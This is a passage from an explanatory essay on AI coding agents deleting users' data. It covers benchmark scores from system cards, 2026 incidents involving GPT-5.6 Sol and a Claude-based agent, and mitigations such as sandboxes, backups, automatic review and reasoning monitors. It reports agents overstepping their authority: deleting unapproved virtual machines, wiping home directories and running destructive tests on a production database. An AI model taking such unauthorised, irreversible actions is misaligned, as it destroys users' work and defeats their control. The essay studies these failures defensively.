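The biggest improvement, 12 points, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had by then also added instructions to Codex's command-line program for the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped the cautious prompting and relied on training, because it wanted the model to work more independently. The score fell by five points, which means about 40% more failures. The table suggests that training wasn't responsible for all of the earlier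 gain, but it can't show how much the prompting contributed, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI doesn't report the number of test cases.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the progress to 88% but pointed out that this still left a 12% failure rate. The test was designed to provoke these failures, so agents should fail far less often in ordinary work.

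An agent could also get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing. OpenAI therefore reports a second score for GPT-5.6, which counts a run only if the agent also completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 0.44, and the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, score 0.37 and 0.32. So in roughly four runs out of ten, Sol protected the data but didn't complete the task correctly.

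### Undoing only its own work

A harder test, introduced with GPT-5.4, shows how little the first one covers. After a long session, the agent has to undo its own changes and leave the simulated user's work as it is. OpenAI reports these results:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's changes perfectly undone | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| User's work preserved | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

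GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the standard test but preserved the user's work only 8% of the time on this one, worse than its predecessor. Its care with edits evidently didn't extend to long cleanups. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on this kind of task, which probably explains much of its improvement, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in nearly half the cases.

Waghmare and Sufi's undo experiments showed that restoring an old copy isn't enough. The agent has to remember which changes were its own, perhaps hours later, and a saved copy of the starting state doesn't contain that information.

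### The warning about GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 system card, dated July 9, 2026, also warns about how the model behaves in real work. OpenAI took recorded coding sessions by its own staff, cut them off partway, and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same points. To protect real files, another model simulated the results of the tool calls, using a copy of the codebase from the time of the original session. When a judge had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

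A monitor then graded each continuation for misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored actual internal use. The company described the absolute rates as low and advised users to supervise the agent, particularly in long sessions.

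The company attributed the problem to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat anything its instructions did not clearly forbid as allowed. It suspected that greater persistence contributed, and found that prompts urging the model to keep going could make the problem worse.

In one internal case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a shared server. When Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

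Asking for general permission to delete virtual machines might not have helped, because the user had already agreed to delete some. The permission had to apply only to the three named machines. Software can easily enforce that by comparing the names in the command with the names the user approved.

### The deletions of July 2026

Within days of the card's date, developers were also reporting data losses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records one involving Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. He was using Codex's highly autonomous "Ultra" mode for a cleanup task when a secondary agent, there to review the work, deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory.

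Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol had decided without prompting to run "destructive integration tests". *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three separate incidents. In one, the developer said the damage began after the requested task was complete.

A third developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files but had backups. Сизов (2026) quotes his post in a Ukrainian news report, *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, and makes the fair point that a few users' complaints are not statistical evidence and that other things on their systems could have contributed. Similar complaints predate GPT-5.6. In a forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user running GPT-5.4 wrote that they had asked Codex to delete unnecessary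 files in one project and it had removed about 700 GB from across the drive. Nobody has verified the report.

On July 16, Willison (2026) reproduced a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened under three conditions:

1. The user had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and with automatic review turned off.
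2. The model tried to change HOME, a variable in which the operating system keeps the location of the user's home directory, so that it would point to a temporary folder.
3. The model then deleted the home directory by mistake.

Deleting a temporary folder after use is good practice, and the command would have been harmless if the variable had pointed to that folder. An agent that weighed irreversibility perfectly could still have made this mistake if it shared the model's false belief that the folder contained nothing of value. Ash was similarly wrong about what its mail reset would remove. Training an agent to respect a user's edits doesn't address this kind of error, because the agent must first recognize that the user's files are involved. Checking the variable's value just before deleting would address it.

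The explanation closely fits Shumer's case but not Lemos's, where the reported cause was a decision to run destructive tests on a live database. That decision looks more like the overreach OpenAI had warned about, and fixing the HOME mistake wouldn't prevent it.

### What OpenAI changed

Sottiaux wrote, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that the system should not behave this way even without its safeguards. He did not blame users for choosing full access. OpenAI planned to update the instructions Codex gives the model, guide more users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports the same plans.

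According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief secondhand summary, OpenAI responded to the deletions by instructing Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthening the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and adding safety training through reinforcement learning. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported the fix on August 20. OpenAI had just removed cautious prompting in favor of training, but with these changes it went back to using instructions and software checks as well.

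In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. Complaints have continued, though. In the GPT-6 Sol bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger puts the damage at over $10,000. This is again one user's unverified account, and it can't show whether such failures have become rarer.

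### Irreversibility in written guidance

OpenAI's confirmation policy is closer to an explicit representation than its training reward is. Under the policy, an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing should ask before certain actions. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single policy into the model. Starting with GPT-5.4, it has trained models to follow a policy written in their instructions, which OpenAI can update quickly and developers can adapt to their own products. People can therefore read and change the rule, although the model still has to apply it.

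The models usually do. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for both financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and 0.94 for other confirmations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.93 in the same categories. The categories group actions by purpose, so they overlap with irreversibility but don't measure it. For example, a payment that the bank will refund is in the same category as one that it won't.

OpenAI also treats needless questions as a fault. One of its tests for GPT-5.6 checks whether agents avoid work by asking permission for tasks they could simply do. A model expected to ask fewer questions and destroy less data has to judge when a task requires permission, and the published scores don't show how it decides.

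Anthropic gives its models reasons instead of categories. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which it also uses in training, tells Claude to weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be, among other things. In it, Anthropic encourages Claude to find ways to keep working on long tasks, such as making choices that are clear and easy to reverse, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. But it asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

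This is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting, put into words. The constitution names the right quantities and explains how they relate, but it doesn't give them values. Claude must therefore estimate how likely a mistake is and how much would be lost, and no step outside the model checks the result.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 describe two ways of testing for destructive or reckless actions, using simulated systems and resampling real coding sessions. A simulation can give the model a chance to destroy something valuable. Real sessions may offer few such chances, but they are closer to how people use the product.

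In April 2026, a Claude-based agent also deleted data belonging to PocketOS, a software company. Gadget Review's *‘I Violated Every Principle’* takes its title from the agent's account of what it had done. A model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, so the account is poor evidence of why the agent acted and no evidence of intent. The article reads too much into it by calling it a confession of sabotage. The phrase does suggest that the agent could state its principles after deleting the data, and that knowing them hadn't been enough to prevent the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" and argued that companies were connecting AI to their systems faster than they were building protections.

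### Judgment, backups and permissions

Trained judgment can protect things that software rules can't easily identify. By default, Codex's sandbox confines edits to the current project and blocks network access. This protects the rest of the computer, but the user's unfinished work is usually inside the project, where the agent must be able to make changes. A rule against deleting files would interrupt the agent every time it removed something it had created. To clean a folder properly, the agent has to judge which files matter to the user, because a fixed list of commands can't identify them.

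The model's judgment is also the only safeguard left when the user turns off the others. The developers who gave Codex full access had no sandbox or automatic review to stop a mistaken command from destroying their files.

Even a carefully trained agent will sometimes destroy data, and this can be very expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per session of destroying work worth $20,000. The expected loss is $2 per session. Better training that halves the chance saves $1 per session. A backup that reduces the loss to $200 worth of repeated work saves $1.98, whether the cause is overreach, a mistaken variable or a failing disk. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, and it won't contain anything the user has done since it was made.

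Some evidence also supports limiting agents' permissions. Vaughan found that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion had happened in full-access mode and none behind the sandbox or the settings that require approval. This is one developer's survey of public complaints, and it can't give a deletion rate without data on how many people use each setting. Still, the sandbox should prevent the HOME mistake, since the home directory lies outside the project. It would have helped Lemos less if his project needed a connection to the live database. In that case, a login that let the agent read the database but not delete from it would have protected the data.

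Confirmation steps are the weakest of the three if they depend on a person reading every request, because people grow less careful after many requests, as Anthropic's testers did. Automatic review avoids that fatigue. In Codex, it rejects high-risk actions, and the GPT-5.6 tests offer some reason to think a reviewer could do this well. OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly in its written reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behavior easier for a monitor to detect. But an agent that wrongly believes it is deleting a temporary folder will describe it as one. A reviewer that reads only the reasoning could therefore miss the HOME mistake, so it also has to check what the command will actually delete.
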